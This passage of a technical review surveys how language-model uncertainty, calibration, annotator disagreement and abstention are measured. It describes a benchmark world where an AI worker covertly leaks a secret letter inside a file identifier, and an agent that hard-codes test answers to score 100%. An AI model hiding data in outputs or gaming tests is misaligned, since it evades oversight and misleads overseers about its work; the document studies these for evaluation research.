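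Singh and colleagues favour reporting the spread and say that a model that is "60% confident" in a disputed case is more valuable than one that reports certainty. However, "I am 60% confident that this is toxic" suggests there is a fact the model might have wrong, while "six in ten annotators called this toxic" describes a disagreement. The second wording is more honest, provided it identifies the annotators, because ten paid workers may not represent the people who will read the comment.

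Adapting to the person asking makes sense when the question is about that person's own standards, such as whether they would find a film too violent, but not when it is about facts. On moral or political questions, adapting could mean telling people whatever they already believe.

Guessing a user's view from their background is also unreliable. Suppose 60% of one demographic group and 40% of another would answer "positive" in group C. Knowing the user's demographic group lowers the error only from 0.50 to 0.40, so a model that can abstain for a penalty of 0.3 should still abstain. Asking which standard the user wants to apply could settle the answer without assuming anything about them. For a general question that doesn't involve a decision, reporting the spread of answers is the better default, because the user can still follow the majority or apply their own standard.

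## Scoring stated confidence when the right answer is a probability

For someone in group C, the best possible answer is a 50% chance of being positive. An ordinary test cannot confirm this, because each test case has only one label, either positive or negative. Testers usually measure accuracy and calibration instead, but a model can get the best possible score on both while stating probabilities that are far from the true ones.

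### What accuracy and calibration leave out

A model that predicts the base rate of 0.575 for everyone in the four-group example is perfectly calibrated, but it discards all 0.410 bits of information that the groups carry about the label.

Log loss does penalise this, because its expected value exceeds the unavoidable conditional entropy by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the forecast from the true probabilities. This avoidable excess splits into two parts. Let q be the forecast, let c be the true share of positives among everyone who receives that forecast, and let D(a ‖ b) be the divergence between labels that are positive with probabilities a and b. Then

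E[D(η ‖ q)] = E[D(c ‖ q)] + E[D(η ‖ c)].

The term with c and q is the calibration loss. The term with η and c is the grouping loss, which arises when a model gives the same forecast to cases with different true probabilities. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that forecasts a 50% chance of heads. The forecast is calibrated whether the coin is fair or the model cannot tell coins biased towards heads from coins biased towards tails.

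The table applies the split to five forecasters, with all losses in bits. The unavoidable part is always 0.574.

| Forecasts for A, B, C, D | Accuracy | Calibration loss | Grouping loss | Total log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.80, 0.50, 0.05 | 80% | 0 | 0 | 0.574 |
| 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.05 | 80% | 0 | 0.106 | 0.680 |
| 0.50, 0.80, 0.50, 0.50 | 57.5% | 0 | 0.357 | 0.930 |
| 0.575 for everyone | 57.5% | 0 | 0.410 | 0.984 |
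| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.01 | 80% | 0.660 | 0.106 | 1.340 |

The forecaster in the second row has the highest possible accuracy and perfect calibration, yet it assigns people in group C a 75% chance when their true chance is 50%. The forecaster in the last row is just as accurate but so overconfident that its log loss is worse than that of always predicting the base rate.

On real data, a tester can measure the total log loss and, with enough cases, estimate the calibration loss. The tester can't measure the grouping loss because it depends on the true class probabilities, which are unknown. A total log loss of 0.93 bits could therefore come from a perfect forecast of a nearly random target or from a poor forecast of a fairly predictable one.

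### When calibration penalises the right answer

Calibration can also be misleading when the reference is a majority vote. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, consider an oracle that knows exactly how annotators split on every item. If 80% of annotators call an item positive, the oracle answers "positive" with 80% confidence. Its answer always matches the majority label, so a calibration test rates its 80% confidence as too low.

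The demonstration used part of ChaosNLI, a set of sentence pairs with 100 labels each, chosen because the original annotators disagreed about them. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. The oracle's error was 0.25, because it always picked the most popular label but its confidence was that label's share of the votes, which averaged 75%. RoBERTa, an ordinary fine-tuned language model, was 74% accurate and had an error of 0.14, so it looked better calibrated than the oracle.

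Temperature scaling, which makes all of a model's predictions less extreme by the same rule, cut RoBERTa's calibration error from 0.14 to 0.03. But the average distance between its predictions and the annotators' distributions fell only from 0.26 to 0.22, on a scale from 0 to 1, and fewer items matched the annotators almost exactly. The calibration error alone would have made the model's probabilities look nearly right.

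This evidence doesn't fully support the paper's title. The oracle fails because the test compares its forecast about a random annotator with the whole panel's verdict. If each item's reference were one label drawn at random from its annotators, the oracle would be perfectly calibrated. Even then, a low calibration error would not show that a model was close to the oracle, because calibration error doesn't measure grouping loss.

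### ProbabilityBench

One way to expose the grouping loss is to invent a world with known true probabilities. *ProbabilityBench*, released in October 2026, does this for text. A program draws a set of hidden factors, a fixed rule turns them into an outcome, and a short memo describes some of the factors. The exact probability for a memo is the share of positive outcomes among the situations that could have produced it, with each situation weighted by how likely it is.

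There are three such worlds:

- In peer review, a paper has eight qualities, such as novelty and technical validity. It is accepted if their weighted sum plus a random adjustment reaches a threshold, unless it has a serious flaw.
- In credit risk, a company defaults if its resources plus a random adjustment fall short of its obligations.
- In covert transfer, an AI worker may have leaked a secret letter by writing it into a 16-letter file identifier, at a position that depends on the type of report.

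Covert transfer has the simplest calculation. The worker encodes the secret letter half the time. When it does, the letter at the critical position always matches the secret. Otherwise, that letter is random and falls within a range of m possible secrets with probability m/26. After a match, the probability of encoding is therefore 26/(26 + m), which is 96% when the memo gives the exact secret (m = 1) and 76% when it gives a range of eight letters. Without a match, the probability is zero.

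Each world has three versions, which differ only in how much the memo leaves out.

| World | Lowest error, least hidden | Lowest error, more hidden | Lowest error, most hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | 3.4% | 9.1% (novelty) | 10.9% (also validity) |
| Covert transfer | 1.9% | 7.4% (4-letter range) | 14.5% (8-letter range) |
| Credit risk | 2.6% | 10.8% (cash buffer) | 16.7% (also debt due soon) |

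Each memo also contains eight irrelevant details, such as the number of figures in a paper. The wording comes from fixed templates, so a reader can recover every visible factor from the text but learns nothing else about the outcome. The probability of the outcome given the text therefore equals its probability given the visible factors.

The main comparison tested 16 models on the middle version of each world. Eight were ordinary language models and eight were "decision models", which return a probability directly. Each model received 25 example memos with their outcomes and then gave probabilities for 900 new cases per world. The score was the KL divergence from the exact probabilities, which is the avoidable part of the log loss.

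GPT-5.6 Terra scored best in peer review, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored best in the other two worlds. One model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was dropped from covert transfer because a content filter blocked some of its replies. Decision models took 10 of the 14 places on the cost frontier, where no cheaper model scored better. The cheapest of them, Perplexity Decider, costs 1% as much per input token as Sonnet 5.5.

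More examples did not always help. In peer review, going from no examples to 50 improved the average score of Jev, a decision model, from 0.248 to 0.203 nats, but worsened GPT-5.6 Luna's from 0.199 to 0.411. Stating the overall acceptance rate of 24.1% for every paper would score about 0.36 nats, which is the mutual information between memo and outcome, so with 50 examples Luna did worse than a forecaster who ignored the memos. Both models improved in credit risk. In covert transfer, Jev barely changed and Luna did best without examples. Luna's results varied widely between samples, so its decline in peer review may not be typical.

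These scores depend on how well a model works out an invented rule from a few examples and how well it states its remaining uncertainty. A poor score could come from a weakness in either.

The known answers can also be used to test the estimators. In peer review and credit risk, nearest-neighbour intervals for the lowest achievable error often lay entirely above the true value, even with 4,000 cases. The problem was worst in the versions with the least hidden information. Removing the irrelevant details reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which distant neighbours pushed a supposed lower bound above the true value.

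Measures of calibration had a similar fault. Multicalibration requires a model to be calibrated within many subgroups at once, and its usual measure is the largest calibration gap in any of them. With around 50 subgroups and ten bins, some gap always appears by chance, so even the true probabilities had a positive measured error at every sample size.

### Perfect scores below the attainable accuracy

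*ProbabilityBench* also tests an agent that can see the test answers. The agent, built on GPT-5.6 Luna, read 50 labelled memos and wrote a program to classify new ones. In a second condition, it also had a file with the 500 test memos and their outcomes, and an instruction to maximise accuracy on that test set.

With the file, agents could reach 100% accuracy, which is above the limit set by the visible information. *ProbabilityBench* then scored the same answers by expected accuracy, which is the average true probability of the answers. On this measure, the agents stayed below the attainable maximum.

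One program for covert transfer shows why. It had the right rule, plus a list of 11 test memos in which the letter matched by accident. When the letter matches, "encoding" is the better answer, with a probability of 26/27. The program answered "no encoding" for these 11 memos, which made it right on all 500 recorded outcomes but lowered its expected accuracy from 98.2% to 96.2%. An agent without the file found the same rule from its 50 memos and reached the maximum expected accuracy of 98.2%, but scored only 97.8% on the recorded outcomes.

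Deleting the answer file would not have exposed the first program, because the list was part of its code. In a credit-risk program that looked up the answers in a file, deleting the file cut test accuracy from 100% to 83.8%.

### Comparing models with human annotators

Outside simulations, the nearest substitute for a true probability is the share of annotators who chose each label. Two studies have used it to test whether language models can predict how people will disagree.

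Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, asked models what proportion of annotators would label a text positive. They used five datasets covering hate speech, preferences between chatbot answers, and positive, negative and ambiguous emotions. They compared ordinary chat models with DeepSeek-R1 reasoning models, which were built on the same base models and trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They tested 60 set-ups, varying the prompt, the model size (from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters) and the way of obtaining a probability.

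In 92.5% of 120 matched comparisons on randomly chosen texts, asking the model for a percentage came closer to the annotators' distribution than drawing ten answers and counting them. Counting answers was usually better at predicting the majority label.

The effect of reasoning was clearest on 200 texts per dataset on which the annotators had disagreed. The table gives the average gap between the predicted and actual share of positive labels, with no examples in the prompt. The language models' figures are averages over five model sizes.

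| Predictor | Chatbot preference | Hate speech | Positive emotion | Negative emotion | Ambiguous emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model, direct answer | 0.272 | 0.233 | 0.294 | 0.279 | 0.223 |
| Chat model, step by step | 0.202 | 0.207 | 0.237 | 0.217 | 0.193 |
| Reasoning model | 0.240 | 0.222 | 0.260 | 0.261 | 0.246 |
| ModernBERT, fine-tuned | 0.094 | 0.246 | 0.148 | 0.153 | 0.138 |

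Ni and colleagues conclude that the reasoning models' training harms their ability to predict disagreement, while step-by-step prompting helps chat models. The table supports the conclusion about prompting, but the one about reasoning models is less clear. They were closer to the annotators than directly answering chat models on four of the five datasets. On all five, however, they did worse than chat models that worked step by step. In a sample of 40 texts where the two kinds of model diverged, the reasoning models mostly treated every annotator as applying the guidelines the same way, while the chat models accounted for people's different backgrounds.

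ModernBERT, a small model fine-tuned on human labels, beat the language models' averages on every dataset except hate speech. But always answering 50% would have beaten every language-model average in the table. The divided texts all had a minority share between one third and one half, so the gap would be at most 0.167.

Selecting texts by their observed disagreement also penalises correct predictions. With five labels each, about a quarter of the people in group B would have labels that split three to two by chance, and so would be selected. For them, the true probability of 0.80 would miss the observed share by 0.24 on average, while an answer of 0.50 would miss it by 0.10. The texts that Ni and colleagues chose at random avoid this problem, and on those texts the reasoning models showed no consistent advantage or disadvantage.

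*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) kept all 28 labels in GoEmotions instead of reducing them to yes-or-no questions. It also used EmoBank, whose annotators rated sentences on three numerical scales. Four models (GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B) each labelled 2,000 texts from each dataset 40 times, which produced 640,000 responses.

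On GoEmotions, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the annotators' and the models' distributions was between 0.45 and 0.59 for the four models and 0.30 for a version of RoBERTa fine-tuned on GoEmotions. This measure runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no label in common. The four models' uncertainty increased only weakly with disagreement among the annotators. The rank correlation between the entropies of the models' and the annotators' distributions was 0.20 to 0.24, compared with 0.47 for RoBERTa.

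The models did best on emotions that people name outright. The correlation between the annotators' and models' rates was 0.63 to 0.76 for gratitude but at most 0.18 for realisation. A correction fitted to human labels reduced the divergence by 12–14% for three of the models but increased it for Qwen3-8B.

Some of the gap may come from the method. Inoshita and colleagues used small models and estimated each model's distribution by repeated sampling, which Ni and colleagues had found to be the weaker approach. RoBERTa had been trained on part of the same collection, so it may have seen some of the test texts.

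### How few labels limit these tests

GoEmotions has three to five annotators per text, and Ni and colleagues required only that each text have more than three labels. With so few annotators, even a perfect forecast looks wrong. Suppose each of three annotators is equally likely to pick any one of four emotions for a comment. A model that gives each emotion 25% would be exactly right, yet its average Jensen-Shannon divergence from the three votes would be 0.27. That is close to RoBERTa's 0.30, although many comments in the dataset are clearer than this one.

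Scoring against only a few labels can also reward overconfidence. Baan and colleagues measure the distance between a forecast and the observed shares, and call it a proper scoring rule. It is proper if the observed shares equal the true probabilities, but not if each share comes from only a few labels. With three labels per person in group B, all three are positive 51% of the time. A forecast of the true probability, 80%, is then 0.205 from the observed share on average, while a forecast of 100% is 0.200 away and so scores better.

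To see what a very good score would look like, Baan and colleagues drew 20 of the 100 votes for each item and used the share each label received as a forecast. RoBERTa's errors were far larger than this human baseline's, both before and after temperature scaling. The baseline scores slightly too well because its 20 votes are among the 100 used to score it, but that cannot account for such a large difference.

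Squared error has a simple remedy that needs only two labels per item. If Y₁ and Y₂ are independent labels for the same item, with positive as 1 and negative as 0, then

E[(q − Y₁)(q − Y₂)] = (q − η)².

The noise in the two labels cancels on average, leaving only the error that a better forecast could avoid. In the four-group example, a model that predicts 0.575 for everyone has an average product of 0.118. This equals the variance of η across the groups, which a constant forecast cannot capture. Two labels are far too few to score any single item this way, but averaging over thousands of items gives an accurate overall score.

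### Telling "evenly split" from "unsure"

This total shows how much a model is missing, but the user needs the model itself to report it. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that gives a 50% chance, based on an X-ray, that a patient will need a cast. The X-ray may be ambiguous, so that doctors would split evenly, or it may be clear to a doctor but the model cannot tell which of two clear cases it is.

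With one label per scan, half the labels are positive in both situations, so no test can tell them apart. If two doctors label each scan independently, the two situations produce quite different pairs of labels. The table shows the possible pairs for cases that all receive a forecast of 50%.

| Cases behind the 50% forecast | Both positive | Labels differ | Both negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ambiguous | 25% | 50% | 25% |
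| Half clearly positive, half clearly negative | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Groups A, C and D together | 38.5% | 23% | 38.5% |

The last row is the model from the first table that could not distinguish A, C and D. If m is the average of η among cases with the same forecast, the total variance of a label divides into

m(1 − m) = E[η(1 − η)] + Var(η).

For these three groups, the total of 0.25 splits into an aleatoric part of 0.115 and an epistemic part of 0.135. The aleatoric part equals half the rate at which pairs disagree. The other 0.135 is epistemic because a model that could tell the groups apart would avoid it.

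Higher-order calibration makes this a requirement. The model outputs a distribution over possible probabilities, which must match the distribution of true probabilities among all cases that receive the same output. A calibrated model therefore gives 50% with certainty only when every such case has a true probability of 50%. For the mixture of A, C and D, it can instead output a distribution over 95%, 50% and 5% with a mean of 50%. Ahdritz and colleagues prove that the aleatoric uncertainty such a model reports is correct on average over those cases, whatever the data distribution.

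A model can meet the requirement without skill if it is honest about what it doesn't know. For example, a model that knows only the base rate can meet it by stating a mean of 0.575 and a variance of 0.118. A user could still act on that statement, because a large variance means the model does not know, while a variance near zero around a mean of 50% means that the input leaves the answer open or that people disagree.

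Johnson and colleagues train a model to estimate the variance by having it predict two labels in turn, seeing the first before it predicts the second. If the model's forecast already equals η for each input, the first label should not change its forecast for the second. If it instead gives A, C and D the same forecast of 0.50, a positive first label should raise its forecast for the second to 0.77, so the variance is 0.50 × (0.77 − 0.50) = 0.135. They call this "cheating" because only a student who does not know the answer gains from looking at someone else's. They prove that a model calibrated on pairs gives the correct mean and variance. On CIFAR-10H, the photographs with about 50 labels each, their variance estimates were better calibrated than those of several existing methods.

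An existing model can also be corrected. Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, use the fact that the product of two labels has an average of η². Fitting one curve to the labels and another to their products gives a corrected mean and variance for each output of the model. With a little random noise added to the outputs, the error of the estimated calibration shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n for n pairs, so halving the error takes about four times as many pairs. Without the noise or a similar restriction, the error may not shrink at all in the worst case.

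Two labels per case are enough for the mean and variance but not for the whole distribution. If every case has η = 0.5, the share of positives in a pair is 0, ½ or 1, so the shares are much more spread out than the true probabilities. In *ProbabilityBench*'s credit-risk world, distributions built from such shares matched other pairs well, with an error of 0.017, but were 0.144 away from the true probabilities. Ahdritz and colleagues prove that this gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k with k labels per item. On CIFAR-10H, their estimates of aleatoric uncertainty also kept improving well beyond two labels. Images whose uncertainty their model marked as mostly epistemic tended to show objects from odd angles or closely cropped, which people recognised easily. Those marked as mostly aleatoric were largely poor or ambiguous pictures that had divided the annotators.

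*Can we trust our models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposes a test called epistemic calibration that needs only one label per case. It checks that outcomes match the average forecast among cases with the same stated spread of probabilities. A model could pass by outputting "either 0% or 100%" for scans whose labels are evenly split, because half of the scans would still be positive. Detecting this mistake would require more than one label per scan.

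Repeated labels can reveal a model's ignorance even when no feasible model could do better. Suppose a classifier sees only encrypted messages and is stuck at 50% on whether each one is a complaint. Two annotators who read the original of a message would agree on its label, so the classifier would fail the test if it claimed that the labels for each message were evenly split. When an outcome happens only once, there are no repeated labels to compare, so a stated variance has to rest on assumptions about which cases are alike.

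## Testing language models on ambiguous and unanswerable questions

Questions typed into a chatbot usually have no repeated labels to compare and no fixed list of possible answers. A tester can judge whether the model identifies a question as open only from the model's text, and must also know why the question is open.

A question may have several readings. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Who voiced the snake in The Jungle Book?", where the answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A question may also leave out a fact needed to answer it. In an example from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a vet has prescribed 5 milligrams of prednisone per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give the dog without mentioning its weight. Sometimes nobody knows the answer, as with the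 side effects of an untested drug. In other cases the answer is on record but the model never learned it, which may well be true of the name of a small town's mayor in 1931.

A question can also have several right answers without being unclear. If someone asks for one component of the fire triangle, heat, fuel and oxygen are all correct. Much of the research calls this ambiguity too, which causes some confusion.

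### Entropy over sampled answers

A classifier gives each label a probability, so its entropy is easy to compute. A language model instead produces text one token at a time, with a new probability distribution at every step. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* that the possible answers are practically unlimited. Many of these answers also mean the same thing.

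Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced in 2023, estimates a model's uncertainty by grouping its answers by meaning. The tester randomly samples several answers to the same question, often ten, and a second model puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. The uncertainty estimate is the entropy of the groups' shares of the answers. "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" belong to the same group, so a model that varies only its wording has an entropy of zero.

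The entropy of a model's answers does not distinguish a question with two right answers from one where the model has not learned which of two answers is right. If five of ten answers to the Jungle Book question are "Sterling Holloway" and five are "Scarlett Johansson", the entropy is 1 bit. It is also 1 bit if the answers to a question about who was mayor in 1931 split evenly between the right name and a wrong one.

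*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber et al., 2025) proves that no formula based only on the model's answer probabilities can avoid this problem. It measures epistemic uncertainty as the avoidable part of the log loss. For a model that splits evenly between two answers, this is zero if the true probabilities are also even, and 1 bit if only one answer is right. Low entropy does not guarantee low epistemic uncertainty either. A model that answers "Johansson" 99% of the time has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, but if half the people asking mean the 1967 film, its avoidable loss is 2.3 bits.

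### Rewriting the question

Bairu Hou and colleagues proposed a way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty in 2024. A model rewrites the question in several ways, each of which settles on one reading, and then answers every version several times. If C is the clarification and Y the answer, the entropy of the pooled answers to question x splits into

H(Y | x) = I(Y; C | x) + E[H(Y | x, C)].

The method uses the first term on the right, the mutual information between clarification and answer, as its measure of the question's ambiguity. It uses the second term, the uncertainty that remains after clarification, as its measure of the model's ignorance. The table gives values in bits for four imaginary models that receive the Jungle Book question with one clarification for each film.

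| What the model does with the clarified questions | Total | Ambiguity | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the right actor for each film | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Is right about 2016 but guesses between two actors for 1967 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Guesses between Holloway and Johansson for both films | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Answers "Johansson" for both films | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The separation works well in the first two rows. The question has two readings in every row, but the last two models' lack of knowledge completely hides the ambiguity. The method can also report ambiguity where there is none, if two clarifications express the same reading in different words and the model answers them differently.

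### How uncertainty measures fail on ambiguous questions

Tomov and colleagues tested the common measures on questions with several right answers. They took each answer's true probability from how often English Wikipedia states the corresponding fact. For the name of a princess in *Frozen*, they counted 188 mentions of Elsa and 91 of Anna, which gives probabilities of 67% and 33%. They did this for 468 questions from *MAQA* (2024), a set of questions with several right answers, and 2,553 from AmbigQA, whose annotators listed the possible readings and answers for questions based on real search queries. For comparison, they used TriviaQA, in which each question is supposed to have one answer.

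The tests used three small open models, each before and after it was trained to follow instructions. The score is the probability that a measure correctly ranks two questions by the model's epistemic uncertainty, so 0.5 is no better than random guessing.

| Measure | TriviaQA | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Probability of the model's answer | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
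| Disagreement among the three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Small network reading the model's internal state | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |

The theory explains why semantic entropy does well on TriviaQA. When a question has one right answer, the avoidable loss is −log₂ of the probability that the model gives that answer. If the entropy is high, no answer has a high probability, so the loss must be high. If the entropy is low, the model is either confidently right or confidently wrong, and a good model cannot often be confidently wrong. Suppose a model gives one answer at least 90% probability on 80% of the questions, and its average log loss is 0.5 bits. Each confident mistake has a loss of at least 3.3 bits, so at most 19% of the confident answers can be wrong.

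Neither argument holds when several answers are right, because a model that spreads its probability across them may be matching the true distribution. On the most ambiguous questions, many of the measures ranked the model's uncertainty in the wrong order more than half the time.

The Wikipedia counts are a debatable standard. A model that always answers "Elsa" is right every time, but it scores as badly uninformed on this test because it never answers "Anna". The near-chance scores may therefore exaggerate the problem for a user who wants any correct answer. Tomov and colleagues obtained similar probabilities from other text collections, but acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models approach such frequencies as their training data grow. The proof that entropy cannot separate the two kinds of uncertainty doesn't depend on the counts.

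### Measuring ambiguity without answers

If a model's ignorance distorts the estimate through its answers, one remedy is to use its interpretations of the question instead. In *From Answers to Interpretations*, Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) ask a model for clarifications, group those that express the same reading, and compute the entropy of the groups. If the question is when *The Office* ended, one group might refer to the British series and another to the American one. The method can also weight each reading by how likely it is.

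They compared this with methods that also use answers, testing on AmbigQA, questions about pictures and database requests. They measured the AUC for telling ambiguous questions from clear ones. The weighted version averaged 0.633, against 0.609 for the best answer-based method. Most of the gain came from the database requests, and the two approaches nearly tied on AmbigQA. Leaving out the answers also reduced the amount of generated text by a factor of 4 to 26.

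Changing only the model that answers the clarified questions gives better evidence for their diagnosis. An estimate of how ambiguous a question is should not depend on which model answers it, but on AmbigQA, using a smaller model from the same family lowered the AUC of the answer-based methods by up to 4.2 points with the same questions and clarifications.

Still, an AUC of 0.633 is too low for a chatbot to rely on when deciding whether to ask a clarifying question. The method also deliberately excludes fully specified questions with several right answers, so it does not solve the problem that Tomov and colleagues raised with cases like the fire triangle. And it counts different readings of a question even when they lead to the same answer. For example, the tallest building in the world may be the same whether one measures to the tip or to the highest occupied floor.

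### Finding the ambiguous words

*Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (Lee, Yoon and Lee, 2026) divides the uncertainty score among the ambiguous phrases, so that the user can see what to clarify, which a single score does not show. In one example, a man in a suit walks into "the bank", and the question is whether he went there to make a deposit. The man could be a customer or a robber, and the bank could be a financial one or a riverbank.

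Suppose all four combinations are equally likely, and the answer is "yes" only for a customer at a financial bank. The answer then has an entropy of 0.811 bits. Clarifying either phrase first removes 0.311 bits on average, and clarifying the other afterwards removes the remaining 0.5. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint gain, averages each phrase's contribution over the two possible orders, which gives each phrase 0.406 bits. These shares add up to the total. Crediting each phrase with what it removes after the other is clear would instead give a sum of 1 bit, which is more than the original entropy.

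The method chooses the reading of each phrase independently, so it also counts unlikely combinations, such as a bank robber on a riverbank. It still did much better than Hou and colleagues' method on AmbiEnt, a set of sentence pairs whose logical relation can depend on the reading. Its AUC was 0.78 against 0.55 with GPT-5.4-mini, and 0.72 against 0.51 with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. On AmbigQA, its AUC was 0.66 against 0.61 with GPT-4, but Hou and colleagues' method was slightly ahead when GPT-5.4-mini answered the questions.

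Lee and colleagues also had a language model play a user who rewrites ambiguous questions after seeing the scores. With a score for each phrase, the model changed 5.5 words on average, and the entropy of the answers fell by about a tenth. With Hou and colleagues' single score, it changed 6.8 words and the entropy rose. Scoring each phrase therefore gave a small improvement with less work for the user.

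### Using ambiguity to predict errors

Knowing that a question is ambiguous can also help in interpreting the entropy. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) train one error predictor for ambiguous questions and another for clear ones. A separate classifier estimates the probability that a question is ambiguous, which determines the weight of each predictor.

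One example question asks how many levels *Pac-Man* has. There are 256, but 21 is also acceptable because the difficulty stops rising there. The model answered correctly, but a predictor that used only semantic entropy gave its answer a 74% chance of being wrong. A variant that adjusts the predicted error for ambiguity put the chance near zero.

The researchers measured how much rejecting the most doubtful answers improves accuracy, on a scale where random rejection scores 0 and perfect rejection scores 1. For Qwen3-14B, adding the ambiguity estimate to semantic entropy alone raised the score from 0.42 to 0.51 on AmbigQA and from 0.64 to 0.76 on TriviaQA. When the predictor already combined six uncertainty measures, the gains shrank to 0.016 and 0.008.

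Estimated ambiguity often helped more than the annotators' labels. On TriviaQA, the annotators' labels raised the semantic-entropy score only to 0.67. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a probability is more useful than a yes-or-no label. Alternatively, the ambiguity classifier may supply other information about likely errors, in which case the gain is not all due to ambiguity.

### Do models abstain?

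A model could measure its uncertainty well and still answer every question. AbstentionBench tests whether models abstain, using 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. These include questions with missing facts, unclear intentions, unknown answers or false premises, and questions about subjective matters or facts that may have changed since training. The main score is recall, the share of these questions on which a model abstains.

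Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models, including GPT-4o and o1. Recall was nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions but close to zero on a set of medical cases with missing details. Model size hardly mattered, as Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters had similar averages.

Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less, on average, than the ordinary models from which developers had built them. They abstained less even in mathematics and science, where they were more accurate on answerable questions. Raising one model's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy but left its abstention the same or worse. The models often expressed doubt while reasoning, then invented the missing fact and gave a definite answer.

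Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured detection and abstention separately in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*. On questions with missing information, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking detected the gap in 52.9% of cases but abstained in only 21.1%. They then tried three remedies: a prompt telling the model to check first whether it had all the necessary information, reinforcement learning that rewarded abstaining when facts were missing, and Judge-Then-Solve, which trains the model to classify a question as answerable or unanswerable before solving it, and to stop if it is unanswerable.

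| Version of Qwen3 | Noticed missing facts | Abstained | Answered answerable questions | Correct on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.9% | 21.1% | 100% | 97.5% |
| With prompt | 72.8% | 65.8% | 98.8% | 94.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 69.4% | 63.6% | 99.0% | 96.1% |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9% | 72.4% | 94.7% | 93.4% |

Reinforcement learning tripled the abstention rate here, so reasoning training does not have to discourage abstention. Its effect depends on what the reward favours, as Kalai and colleagues argued about grading. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) provides similar evidence. The prompt achieved most of the improvement without any training, and even Judge-Then-Solve failed to recognise more than a quarter of the questions with missing facts.

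*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable, even when they answer an unsolvable one. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) used such internal signals to decide when a model should abstain or ask a question, and performed nearly as well as a system that had the true labels. These results are consistent with the poor scores of internal measures in Tomov and colleagues' tests, because recognising that a question lacks a necessary fact is a different task from estimating how far the model's answers are from the true distribution.

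### Answer, ask or abstain

Tang and colleagues argue that the right response to an ambiguous question depends on the model's knowledge. Under their rule, a model should abstain if it can give no valid answer, answer if it can give exactly one, and ask the user to clarify if it can give several. For example, a model with information about both Jungle Book films should ask which one the user means, but if it has information about only the 2016 film, it should answer for that film.

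One way to count a model's answers to a question is to have the model list all the plausible ones, write a clarified question for each, and answer each clarified question several times. An answer counts if the model repeatedly gives it in response to its clarified question. For "Sterling Holloway", for example, the model should write a question about the 1967 film and then answer that question with "Sterling Holloway".

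Tang and colleagues tested this on four models, including GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. Using the number of surviving answers to decide whether to answer, ask or abstain generally worked better than asking the model to decide directly. Explaining the rule in the prompt brought little consistent improvement. Tang and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Su and Cardie, which found that models often recognise an ambiguous question when asked about it, but answer it anyway in ordinary use.

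The extra steps help stronger models less. F1 scores the recovered answers by combining the share of listed answers that are valid with the share of valid answers that are listed. On AmbigQA, the method raised GPT-5.4-mini's F1 to 47%, from 38% when the model was asked once for all plausible answers. GPT-5.5's F1 rose only from 47% to 49%.

The rule is also too lenient for a model with gaps in its knowledge. If a user means the 1967 film, "Scarlett Johansson" is wrong, even if it is the only answer the model knows. A model can know that other versions exist without knowing their casts, and it could then say that its answer is for the 2016 version. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out readings that a model recognises but cannot answer.

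### What a fair test has to control

A model that declines every question has perfect recall on the unanswerable ones, so each unanswerable question needs an answerable twin. If the dog's owner adds that the dog weighs 20 kilograms, the answer is 100 milligrams, and a model that still declines is wrong. AbstentionBench makes twins for three mathematics and science datasets by deleting everything before the final question. This is simple, but the shortened question may look obviously incomplete. Replacing the needed fact with an irrelevant one of similar length, such as the dog's age, would make the test harder.

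Differences in wording can also distort the results of studies of internal signals. Staliūnaitė and colleagues discuss an earlier study that compared ambiguous questions with clarified versions. The signal was strongest in the network's early layers, which mainly process wording, so the method may have detected the extra words instead of the ambiguity.

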